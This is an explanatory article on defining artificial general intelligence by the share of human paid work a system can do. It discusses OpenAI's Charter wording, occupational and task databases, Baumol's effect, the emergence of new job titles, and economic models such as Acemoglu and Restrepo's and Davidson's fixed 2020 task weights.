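# Defining AGI by Human Work When the Work Keeps Changing

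## What it means to define AGI by human work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across a wide range of activities, as opposed to one with a single purpose such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about how wide the range has to be and how anyone would know that a system had covered it. One common answer refers to paid work. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Job-based definitions like this one set their threshold by how much paid human work a system can do. They all face the difficulty that the work people do for pay changes over time, partly because of automation.

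The idea of defining AGI by human work is older than OpenAI. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud described AGI as usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *AGI*, a primer from METR, a group that tests AI systems, quotes Gubrud and several later definitions. The definition METR chose is also based on work. It describes AI that can take over the "vast majority" of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that take months.

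Defining AGI by work is attractive because it ties an abstract term to consequences that people can observe. Intelligence is hard to define even in humans. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. Someone who defines AGI by work can set that dispute aside and ask whether the accounts a machine prepares balance, or whether an employer would pay for the result. Work is also part of why governments and companies care about AGI, since a machine that could do most paid work might change who earns a living and how. Some older tests were just as concrete but had much less at stake. The "coffee test", often attributed to Steve Wozniak of Apple, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, which it could do without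 much effect on anyone's wages.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the Charter wording ranks economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and other things of value, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. A defender can reply that they want to track economic disruption. Johnson also said that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. This point is harder to answer, because all of those things change.

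### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Applying a job-based definition of AGI requires a list of existing work, which can be organized by task, job or occupation. A task is a unit of work, such as taking a blood sample. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. An occupation is a class of similar jobs in official statistics. For example, US statisticians classify the job of "coronary care unit staff nurse" under the occupation of registered nurse.

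All federal agencies must use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) when they publish statistics on occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, describes a hierarchy that runs from 23 major groups, such as legal occupations or construction, down to 867 detailed occupations. The committee that maintains the SOC sorts jobs mainly by the work people do and only sometimes by their training. Many people do more than one kind of work, and they are classified by the kind that requires the most skill. A sales manager who also sells counts as a sales manager if managing is the more skilled part, even if selling takes up more hours. Counting workers by occupation therefore gives only a rough idea of which tasks they spend their time on.

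The government is slow to add new occupations to the list. It first issued the list in 1977, with 662 detailed occupations, and last revised it in 2018; the next version should come into use in 2028. The committee admits an occupation only if the Bureau or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it, which depends partly on how many people already do it. Until an occupation is added, the government counts its workers in residual categories whose titles end in "All Other".

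O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, is the standard source for tasks. Its 2019 list of occupations has 1,016 entries, and it supplies task statements for 923 of them, with data from people who do the work and experts on the occupation. The tasks also change. O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file for release 31.0, from 2026, lists 338 new or revised tasks. According to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, an earlier release added drone-related tasks to 55 occupations without changing the occupations' names.

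Each O\*NET release updates only part of the database, so the ratings always come from a mixture of years. Release 31.0, for example, updated the task ratings of 205 occupations. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) points out that the surveys behind the database are updated slowly and that their design does not suit research on change over time. These lists were also not made to judge machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the SOC exists only for statistics, and that people who use it for other purposes have no influence on how it develops.

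### The choices that the Charter sentence leaves open

Anyone who wanted to apply the Charter sentence to an actual system would have to make at least eight decisions for themselves.

The first two concern the word "work". The SOC covers work for pay or profit and omits occupations that only volunteers perform. A definition that relied on it would ignore cooking and child care at home, which clearly have economic value. Whether to include physical work is a bigger question. Nothing in the Charter excludes it, and at least seven of the 23 major groups, including farming and construction, consist mostly of it. Yet many people now use "AGI" to mean what a person could do at a computer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped their connection to the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.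 The Charter also doesn't specify a date for the work. "Work" could refer to what people did for pay in 2018, when OpenAI published the sentence, or to what they do for pay when somebody applies it.

Testing whether a system outperforms people at "most" work requires both a unit and a fraction. If a system outperformed people at 60% of the tasks in every one of the 867 occupations, it would pass the halfway mark in a count of tasks but score zero in a count of occupations it could take over completely. A plain count also treats rare and daily tasks alike, so it makes sense to weight tasks by a measure such as hours or pay. Pay seems closest to "economically valuable", but official surveys report wages by occupation, while O\*NET rates tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. A researcher would therefore need a rule for dividing each occupation's wages among its tasks, and two reasonable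 rules could give different totals. As for the fraction, "most" ordinarily means more than half, while METR requires the "vast majority".

The definition also depends on which humans the system is compared with. A typical adult cannot set a fracture or draft a contract, so a system could beat typical adults at a great deal of specialised work and still be useless to a hospital or a law firm. The median worker in each occupation is a higher standard, and the best specialist is higher still. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale of AGI levels that makes the comparison group explicit, from unskilled people at the bottom to all skilled people at the top, but Scientific American noted that they did not specify which tasks to test or how to establish the human benchmarks. The Charter also does not address cost, so it is unclear whether a system that did excellent legal work at ten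 times a lawyer's fee would count as outperforming the lawyer.

"Highly autonomous" is OpenAI's only guidance on supervision. It presumably rules out a system that needs a person's approval at every step, but it is less clear whether it rules out one that works alone for a week and then needs an expert to spend a day checking the work. The length of the work matters too, because a system might do every hour-long piece of an engineering project well and still lose track of the whole over several months. This is perhaps why METR mentions months-long projects.

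The remaining decision is whether the definition requires only that a system could do the work (feasibility) or that people actually use it to do so (adoption). "Outperform" suggests feasibility. Adoption can lag feasibility by years while firms reorganise and regulators reach decisions, and it may never follow for human-reserved work, such as serving on a jury. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to forecasters having different targets or definitions in mind, but finds that substantial disagreement remains among people who share a definition and the same information.

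This last choice somewhat weakens the case for using work as a yardstick. Employment and wage figures reflect what firms have adopted, so somebody has to test separately for what is feasible. A few definitions avoid this testing by looking only at economic effects. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10%. These are much easier to check, but whether they are met depends on sales, competition and economic policy as well as on what the machine can do.

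### Whether OpenAI has changed its definition

OpenAI has not specified these details. In June 2026, the Charter on its website still carried the 2018 sentence, with nothing added about dates, weights, cost or the comparison group. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), an April statement from the company's chief executive, restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

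OpenAI also uses a second definition, which doesn't mention work. By April 2024, its *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded, "Which humans? Smarter at what?", and both questions also apply to the Charter's definition.

The difference became visible in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave the company's definition as "generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gave the definition based on work, but changed "most" economically valuable work to "all", which is a far higher bar. Brockman did not choose between them and left users to decide for themselves.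 When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from the trade publication The New Stack. Information Age reported that Altman had recently gone further and dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". On this evidence, the Charter sentence remains OpenAI's formal definition, but the company's leaders no longer seem much interested in applying it.

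### One occupation, two verdicts

Tax preparation shows how much one of these choices can matter. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Axios reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which a US employer reports a worker's wages. Someone may still need to check the draft, so the demonstration alone does not show whether Astra outperforms tax preparers even at this task.

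Suppose instead that a machine prepares simple returns better than any human preparer, unsupervised and at lower cost, but can do none of a preparer's other work. Suppose also, with invented figures, that of every $100 clients spent on tax preparers in 2020, $60 went to simple returns, $25 to interviews about their circumstances and $15 to help with letters from the tax authority. By the 2020 list, the machine outperforms people at most of the work (60%).

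As more people use the machine, simple returns become very cheap, and clients spend the savings on advice about more complicated affairs. By 2030, only $10 of every $100 they spend on tax help goes to simple returns. Measured against the 2030 list, the same machine outperforms people at 10% of the work, far short of "most", though it has lost none of its abilities. The result changed because the machine was good enough, and cheap enough, to lower the price of the work it does.

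A careful drafter could settle several of the other choices once and for all. "More than half", "the median worker in the occupation" and "without human review" would mean much the same in 2050 as they do now, even if the workers themselves had changed. The date is harder, because either simple answer causes trouble as the years pass. A fixed list drifts away from the work people actually do, and a list that keeps up with the economy moves the threshold, partly in response to the very machines under judgement. There are five main positions on what to do about it:

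1. Fix the list at a base year, and judge every later system against the tasks people did for pay in that year, weighted by what they earned for them.
2. Use the economy of the day, and judge each system against the tasks that make it up when someone applies the definition, at their value on that day.
3. Cover all the work a human could do, including work that does not exist yet, much as surveys of AI researchers do when they ask about machines that can perform every task or every occupation.
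4. Look at learning instead of a list, and ask whether a system can pick up new work as a person can, an approach with roots in the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test".
5. Give up on a threshold based on work, and describe what AI systems can do, or what effects they have, in some other way.

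## How automation changes the work a definition refers to

A list of paid work goes out of date in three ways. Work that machines take over becomes cheap, so it makes up a smaller share of spending. Jobs keep their names while the tasks inside them change. People also take up new work that the list doesn't include. Economists have studied these changes mostly to find out whether machines take away people's livelihoods. Their results also matter for a job-based definition of AGI, because each change alters the score a machine would get even if the machine stays the same.

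### Automated work becomes cheap

Farming is the clearest case. It employed roughly three in four American workers in 1800, about two in five in 1900 and fewer than one in fifty today. Tractors, fertiliser and better seed let far fewer people grow the country's food, and later generations found work in factories, offices, hospitals and schools. Farm machinery alone could have done most of the work Americans did in 1800, but the same machinery would cover less than 2% of work weighted by today's employment.

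Agricultural employment is low, and Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that agriculture's share of GDP is also falling towards zero, as is manufacturing's in many countries. Low employment alone might only mean that farms need few people, but the falling share of GDP shows that spending has moved as well.

The usual explanation goes back to the economist William Baumol, whose *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into a "progressive" and a "non-progressive" sector. Output per worker grows faster in the progressive sector over the long run, as *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* explains. Suppose a shirt factory learns to make ten times as many shirts per hour of work, and wages double everywhere because hospitals have to raise pay to keep their nurses from leaving for the factory. The labour cost of a shirt falls to a fifth of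 what it was, while the cost of an hour of nursing doubles. Nursing then takes up a larger share of total spending, unless shoppers buy at least ten times as many shirts for every hour of nursing as they did before. Economists call this Baumol's effect, or the "cost disease".

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) looked for the effect in US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Prices in technologically stagnant industries clearly rose relative to prices in other industries, and their real output fell behind. Even so, their share of spending in the economy grew.

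Aghion and his co-authors tie the effect directly to automation. In their model, machines can produce a fraction β of all goods without labour, and the remaining goods still need people. The ratio of spending on automated goods to spending on everything else is

(β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is the amount of labour, and ρ is a negative number that expresses how badly one good substitutes for another. The first factor rises as machines take over more goods. The second falls as capital accumulates, because plentiful capital makes automated goods cheap and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price.

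The two factors can cancel out. With ρ = −1, if machines produce half of all goods and there are two units of capital for each unit of labour, the ratio is 1 to 2, so automated goods account for a third of spending. If machines come to produce nine tenths of all goods and capital per unit of labour grows to 162, the ratio is 81/162, which is again 1 to 2, so automated goods still account for a third of spending.

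The figures above are invented, but Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that behaves in much the same way. Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the goods that still need labour. The automated share of GDP rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even as almost all goods become automated. The few goods that still need labour are "weak links", essential and hard to improve, and they account for the other two thirds of spending. If real economies worked like this, AI could learn to do nearly everything and never account for half of the economy by value. However, the result depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation, and Aghion and colleagues say economists do not yet know enough to settle that.

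Baumol's effect also depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. Machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, notes that the number of weaving jobs nevertheless increased, because cloth became so cheap that people bought much more of it. The mechanised loom still put many thousands of artisans out of work, as Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment. But the case shows that work can become more important to the economy for decades while machines take over most of it. A drafter therefore cannot predict from a machine's abilities alone how important the work it does will later be.

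### Jobs keep their names while their tasks change

Automation has hardly ever abolished a whole occupation. If it did so more often, people could see when a list of occupations had gone out of date, because the list would contain jobs that nobody did. The economist Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. He could attribute the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Press reports usually give the total as 270. The World Economic Forum reported the finding in *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60 years* (2017). Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 other occupations disappeared for lack of demand and five because their technology became obsolete. More than 230 still existed in some form.

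Bessen's finding is narrower than headlines suggest, because he counts an occupation as automated only if machines took over its tasks. Telegraph operators do not qualify, since their whole industry became obsolete. Statisticians merge occupations that become too small, so he had to judge what had happened to each one they had renamed or absorbed. An occupation can also stay on the list after losing most of its workers, as local telephone operators did. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching in American cities between 1920 and 1940, their number fell by 50 to 80% within a decade.

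Even elevator operators kept their jobs long after machines could replace them. According to Fox News, automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took about another fifty years to feel comfortable riding in them. The job would have counted as automated about fifty years earlier under a test of what machines could do than under a test of what people used them for.

Bessen argues that complete automation is rare because machines take over tasks, while employers hire people to do bundles of tasks. Predictions that ignore the rest of the bundle tend to go wrong. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, working with a group of machine learning researchers, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 of the 70 occupations they considered, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen observed that three years later none of the 37 had been completely automated.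 Employment figures cannot show whether the researchers had misjudged the technology or obstacles to using it had kept people in their jobs.

Cash machines partly automated the bank teller's job by taking over much of the cash handling, which was once a large part of the work. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by about 2% a year between 2000 and the mid-2010s. Bessen (2015), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports that routine cash handling became less important to the job, while marketing and dealing with customers became more important. Someone who had listed "bank teller" among the occupations a machine must be able to do would have to say whether that meant counting banknotes or persuading a customer to open a savings account.

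Tasks also move from one occupation to another. Before the 1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who produced a pasted-up version for the designer to mark and return. Desktop publishing software then let designers revise a page on screen, so they began to do the composition themselves, and it became far quicker. The number of typesetters fell and the number of designers rose. A list that recorded only occupations would show those changes, but it would not show that designers were now doing some of the typesetters' work.

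Partly automated occupations often grow. Bessen estimates that between 1980 and 2013, the average level of computer use in an occupation was associated with about 1.7% more employment growth a year. Much of this growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industries, and the net figure was 0.45%. In the 2015 draft, the two estimates were 0.9% and −0.07%, so it is uncertain whether the net effect is positive. But both drafts found that occupations that used computers more grew faster. An occupation's weight can therefore rise even as the weight of an automated task within it falls.

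Researchers who measure how much tasks change within occupations need records of what people did at work decades ago, which are hard to find. The economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener (2006) used West German surveys of workers' activities and found that occupations required more complex skills at the end of the 1990s than in 1979, especially where computers had spread fastest. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (World Economic Forum, 2020) extracted tasks, skills and technologies from about 8.7 million newspaper job advertisements published between 1940 and 2000, and matched the job titles to official occupation codes. They found a large shift from routine tasks to analytical and interpersonal ones, a substantial part of it within narrowly defined job titles.

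Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) separated two reasons why the average worker's tasks might change. Americans will do less filing if the country has fewer filing clerks, or if the same number of clerks each spend less of the day filing. Freeman and colleagues measured both kinds of change between 2005 and 2015 and found that the second kind, change within occupations, dominated. Official figures on how many people work in each occupation therefore miss most of the change in tasks during that decade.

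Generative AI has begun to change office work in the same way, most visibly in programming. Tawil cites leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who say they have automated almost all of their coding, though they are still engineers. Tawil expects that, at least in the short term, people who manage AI agents will set the direction, give feedback and check the results. A programmer's job description in 2018 might barely have mentioned these tasks.

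There is less evidence for the rest of the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first few years. Their tasks may still have changed. An office worker who drafts letters in half the time and spends the time saved with clients works the same hours for the same pay. Job advertisements are better evidence of such changes. Ruan also describes a 2022 study of advertisements, done before chatbots were common, in which Acemoglu and colleagues found that exposure to AI was associated with demand for new skills as well as the redundancy of old ones.

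A definition of AGI can give very different results depending on whether it counts tasks or occupations. If it counted only fully automated occupations, sixty years of technical progress after 1950 would have scored 1 out of 271. Counting automated tasks would have given a much higher score, but only if someone had recorded the tasks of 1950 in enough detail to count them.

### New work appears

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its coders use an index of about 30,000 job titles to match each description to an official occupation. If coders keep finding a title they cannot place, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The index therefore records, decade by decade, work that had become common enough to need a name.

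*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index to find new job titles. The added titles include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018. The researchers matched titles by computer, then removed rewordings by hand. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already listed "software developer".

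Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans who had jobs in 2018 worked under titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. But the bureau does not publish the number of workers under each title, so they inferred it. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers held them.

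The same four economists have since tested this shortcut in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026). They used confidential survey data from 2011 to 2023 in which workers described their own jobs, and matched each description to the index. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles added since 1970, while the shortcut would have given about a third.

The 60% figure is probably too high, but nobody has yet replaced it by repeating the direct count for titles added since 1940. The error may be smaller over this longer period, because new titles take time to attract workers and those from the 1940s and 1950s have had decades to do so. The direct count also tends to underestimate the share of work in new titles, because it required a closer match for new titles than for old ones and missed any title that appeared after 2018. A cautious reading is that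 new titles account for a large part of American work, but possibly less than half.

A new job title does not always mean a new kind of work. Tawil goes further than the evidence in writing that 60% of jobs in 2018 were "in professions that did not exist in 1940". "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but restaurants had employed people to choose and serve wine long before that, though too few to justify a separate entry. Autor and colleagues say that new work is often new expertise in an existing activity, such as an electrician specialising in solar panels, or a niche, such as nail care, that has found a bigger market. A task list from 1940 would cover much of what these people do, but not all of it. A machine that could wire any house built in 1940 might still be unable to install a solar panel.

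The index can also lag behind new kinds of work. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". Ten years later they wrote "Inventor, aeroplane". "Airplane designer" did not get its own entry until 1950. The index can't show which kinds of work have died out either, because the bureau keeps old titles in case somebody uses them again.

Some new work arises for reasons other than technology. The 2026 paper used a language model to separate new job titles created by technical change, such as wind turbine erector, from those that were not, such as drama therapist. People checked a sample and agreed with 95% of the labels. About a third of the recent workers in new titles had jobs created by technical change. The rest did work that had probably emerged because people had become richer or older, or had changed their tastes. A list of paid work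 would therefore go out of date even if automation stopped.

Automation does not reliably create new work in the occupations it affects. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of workers' tasks and, separately, of what workers produce. A patent for a machine that sorts mail resembles the tasks of postal workers, while a patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the service a nail technician sells. New job titles tended to appear in occupations exposed to patents like the fingernail one, which make a worker's output better or more varied. Patents like the mail-sorting one did not predict new job titles, and employment fell in the occupations most exposed to them.

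New work also pays slightly more than comparable old work. In the 2011–2023 data, jobs with titles added between 2000 and 2018 paid about 5% more than jobs that existed in 1970, after adjusting for workers' education, occupation, industry and location. The premium was under 2% for titles from 1980 to 2000, and there was none for titles from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think this is because new expertise is scarce at first and then spreads, though their data cannot rule out that the older titles never paid a premium. A list weighted by pay would count the newest work somewhat more than a list weighted by the number of workers.

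### An example with four tasks

This example uses invented figures to show how these changes combine. An economy starts with three tasks, A, B and C, and the base-year basket is what people earn for them in the starting year. AI then learns to do A and B, and employers hand both over to it completely. Years later, A and B are cheap, C has become more valuable, and people have begun to do a new task, D. The current basket consists of the tasks in the economy at that later date, with their value at the time. Each column adds up to 100.

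| Task | Base-year basket | Current basket | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 25 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 15 | 38 | No |
| D | – | 50 | No |

AI covers 85% of the base-year basket, since A and B earned 60 and 25. It covers 12% of the current basket and none of the work that people still do for pay, which now consists of C and D. All three figures correctly describe the same AI on the same day, but only the first would qualify it as AGI under a definition that required "most" work.

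Baumol's effect accounts for most of the fall from 85% to 12%. Without D, the old tasks would be worth 50 in the later year, and AI's 12 would be 24% of that. Adding D halves AI's share to 12%. Measured by number of tasks, AI's share would have fallen much less, from two out of three to two out of four.

The columns contain shares, so they do not show whether A and B became less valuable in absolute terms. If the economy had grown tenfold, the two tasks would together be worth 120 in base-year units, more than the 85 they started with. A company that sold AI to do them might be thriving even as its product counted for less and less by the second measure.

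If employers hand over every task as soon as AI can do it, the only work left for people is work that AI cannot do, so the score stays at zero however capable AI becomes. The 12% score, by contrast, would rise to 62% if AI could also do D, so it depends heavily on whether AI can take up new work as readily as old. The example by itself shows only that a definition has to specify which basket of work it uses, though the computer scientist Julian Togelius sees this history as a reason to abandon work-based thresholds altogether.

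### A model in which the automated share stands still

*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) models an economy in which automation and the creation of new tasks continue indefinitely. The model numbers tasks along a line from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. At any time, the economy uses only the tasks between N − 1 and N. When somebody invents a new task, N rises and the oldest task drops out of use.

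People can do every task in the range, but machines can do only those up to a second number, I. The share of current tasks that machines can do is the distance from the bottom of the range to I, which is I − (N − 1), or I − N + 1.

If N = 10 and I = 9.3, the economy uses the tasks from 9 to 10, and machines can do those from 9 to 9.3, which is 30% of them. If N later rises to 10.7 and I to 10, the economy uses the tasks from 9.7 to 10.7, and machines can do those from 9.7 to 10, which is again 30%.

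Meanwhile, the share of the first year's tasks that machines can do has risen from 30% to 100%, because all of those tasks lie at or below 10. The share of current tasks they can do has not changed, and it will not change as long as N and I keep rising by the same amount. Seven tenths of the original tasks, those from 9 to 9.7, are no longer part of the economy.

That last detail distinguishes this model from the one with automated goods and weak links, in which old goods stay in use and become cheap, as food did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, old tasks disappear because they no longer fit with the newer ones. Their example is 19th-century bookkeeping methods, which are of no use in a computerised office. In real economies, some old work becomes cheap and some disappears. In both models, the automated share of the economy can hold steady for a very long time while machines keep improving.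 Falling prices hold the share down in the model by Aghion and colleagues, which builds partly on Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model, the arrival of new tasks holds it down.

The model also distinguishes feasibility from adoption. Firms use machines for a task only if machines are cheaper than people. If wages are low enough, firms automate only up to a point below I, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call I\*, and people go on doing tasks that machines could do. The share of tasks actually automated is then I\* − N + 1. In the simplest version of the model, the remaining share equals the labour share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. In the example above, the labour share would be 70% in both years if firms automated everything they could.

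Acemoglu and Restrepo give a reason why N and I might rise together. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, it lowers the cost of producing things with labour. Inventors then have less to gain from replacing workers and more to gain from creating tasks for them, until the balance returns. But if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages, nobody has sufficient reason to create new tasks, and machines end up doing everything. Following a remark by the economist Wassily Leontief, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare this outcome to the fate of horses. They think people are better placed than horses were because people have an advantage over machines in new and complex tasks. Their model assumes this advantage, but an AI that learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people do would remove it.

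Recent evidence suggests that automation has been outpacing the creation of new work, so that in the model I has been gaining on N. The US labour share was fairly stable for much of the 20th century, but Autor and colleagues report that it has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s. In their earlier work on patents, they also found signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while the effect of innovations that create new work has not grown. They warn, however, that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion.

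According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, what happens next depends on why automation pulled ahead. If inventors had a run of luck with labour-saving machines, the labour share should return to its old level. If automation has become permanently easier relative to creating new tasks, the economy should settle on a new path with a lower labour share. The automated share of the economy would then level off at a higher level, perhaps 45% instead of 30%, while machines continued to take over successive generations of tasks.

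## Fix the list of work at a base year

A drafter can keep the threshold fixed by defining AGI against the work people did in a particular year. For example, AGI could mean a system that can do most, or nearly all, of what people did for pay in 2020, weighted by what they earned. Later changes in the economy cannot alter this base-year basket. The AI in the four-task example would still score 85% fifty years later, however cheap A and B became and however many new tasks people took up. Two people who disagree about whether a system qualifies can at least use the same tasks and weights, even if they are working decades apart.

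A dated list is also easy to understand for people living near its date. An accountant who hears that machines can do 80% of the work people do today learns how much of the work she knows could change. If she heard that AI would account for 12% of the economy in 2060, she couldn't tell whether AI had hardly mattered or had made most of today's work almost free.

### A telephone call from 1800

In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, ParrotRobot (2025) complained that OpenAI's definition doesn't explain what counts as "most" work. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, but it would sound absurd to say that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would rather measure AI's share after the economy has adjusted.

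A user called robo disagreed, and imagined someone in 1800 who wants to know how much mechanised farm equipment will matter to humanity. This person telephones 2025 and asks what share of the economy comes from such equipment, or from farming that relies on it. The share is tiny. The caller then asks about top hats, learns that their share is also tiny, and concludes that neither will be important.

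The caller is mistaken because a product can have a small share of the economy for two reasons. People may not want much of it, as with top hats, or it may have become cheap, as food did. We can tell these cases apart with the base-year basket, because farming made up most of the work of 1800 and hat-making can only have been a small part of it.

In an addition to the comment, robo described a case closer to AI, in which AI can do any remote job for almost nothing but work that needs human hands still pays well. AI's share of spending might then be small, even though it did all office work.

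These examples are good evidence that a base-year basket measures importance, but weaker evidence that it measures general intelligence. Farm machinery transformed the economy of 1800, but nobody thinks it is AGI. ParrotRobot similarly replied that ordinary software might gradually take over half of today's tasks in 50 years, and that this would not feel like the arrival of AGI to the people living through it.

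### Davidson's 2020 weights

Davidson (2023) worked out a version of the position in detail in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate how much time would pass between AI with a large economic impact and AI that could do all cognitive work. To measure progress from one to the other, he used the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

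The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the formula:

weight of task T = (total pay people earn while doing T) / (total pay people earn)

Each worker's contribution to the top line is the time they spend on the task multiplied by their hourly wage. A nurse who earns $40 an hour and spends five hours a week taking blood adds $200 a week to that task's weight. In the report's more exact version, a task's weight is x if doing 1% more of it would have raised GDP in 2020 by x%. The two versions agree if the economy allocates work efficiently.

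Davidson fixes the weights at 2020 because he expects Baumol's effect to reduce the economic importance of whatever AI automates.

"Cognitive" work includes anything a person could in principle do remotely and anything the brain does in a physical job. When a plumber looks at a leak and decides how to fix it, that counts, though turning the wrench does not. Including the thinking in physical jobs makes the list more complete but harder to write, because nobody pays plumbers separately for deciding what to do.

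Davidson counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and reorganise their work, and could finish within a year if they made it one of their priorities. This definition requires more than technical feasibility but less than actual adoption. An AI that could profitably handle billing after a hospital spent six months rebuilding its records would count even if no hospital adopted it, but one that required three years of rebuilding would not.

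He also distinguishes between performing tasks and automating them. To automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, AI must be able to do them, and there must be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does them now. His two milestones are the points at which AI could readily automate 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Since the world pays people roughly $50 trillion a year, 20% corresponds to about $10 trillion of work. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

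In his simulations, the median time between the two milestones was about three years. A forecast like this needs a fixed list. If the list were updated as the economy changed, the 20% and 100% milestones would refer to different lists of work, and the time between them would be hard to interpret.

### Where the present gets back in

Davidson concedes in a footnote that the economy does not literally have a fixed set of tasks. If people introduce new tasks, AI that can do everything on the 2020 list may be unable to do some of the work that exists when it arrives. Davidson discusses this objection, along with four others, in an appendix to *Takeoff speeds report*, "Value-weighted cognitive tasks", and thinks it has "some force".

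He replies by treating a task that seems new as a new use for an old one that AI cannot yet do. If people began to pay for help in choosing between AI doctors, for instance, the model could represent this as more demand for advice. Tasks that AI cannot do already become more important in his model, and anyone who expects a lot of new work can strengthen that effect. He adds that estimates of the computing power needed to train AGI should allow for any new tasks. He still worries that a model with a fixed set of tasks may mislead in other ways, and says the objection makes him see the percentage as less useful and meaningful.

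The reply works better for a forecast than for a definition. A growth forecast needs only a roughly correct estimate of how much work is left for humans. A definition is used to judge a particular system, so somebody must decide whether each new kind of work is an old task. If the list describes tasks loosely enough ("give advice"), no work ever counts as new, and a machine that gives tax advice gets credit for kinds of advice it cannot give. Allowing for newly introduced tasks also means that the 100% milestone no longer refers only to 2020.

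Whether AI can "readily" do a task also depends on when the question is asked. According to the appendix, automating one task can make neighbouring tasks easier to automate, because it standardises the work around them. A clinic that keeps its records in a database can automate its scheduling with a weaker AI than a clinic that still uses paper. The same AI could therefore score higher on the 2020 list in 2035 than in 2025 because offices had changed. Profitability depends on the date too. If a task died out in 2030, no organisation would profit from automating it in 2040, so on a literal reading it would count as something AI cannot readily do. Judging profitability at base-year wages and demand would avoid this, but Davidson's wording does not specify that.

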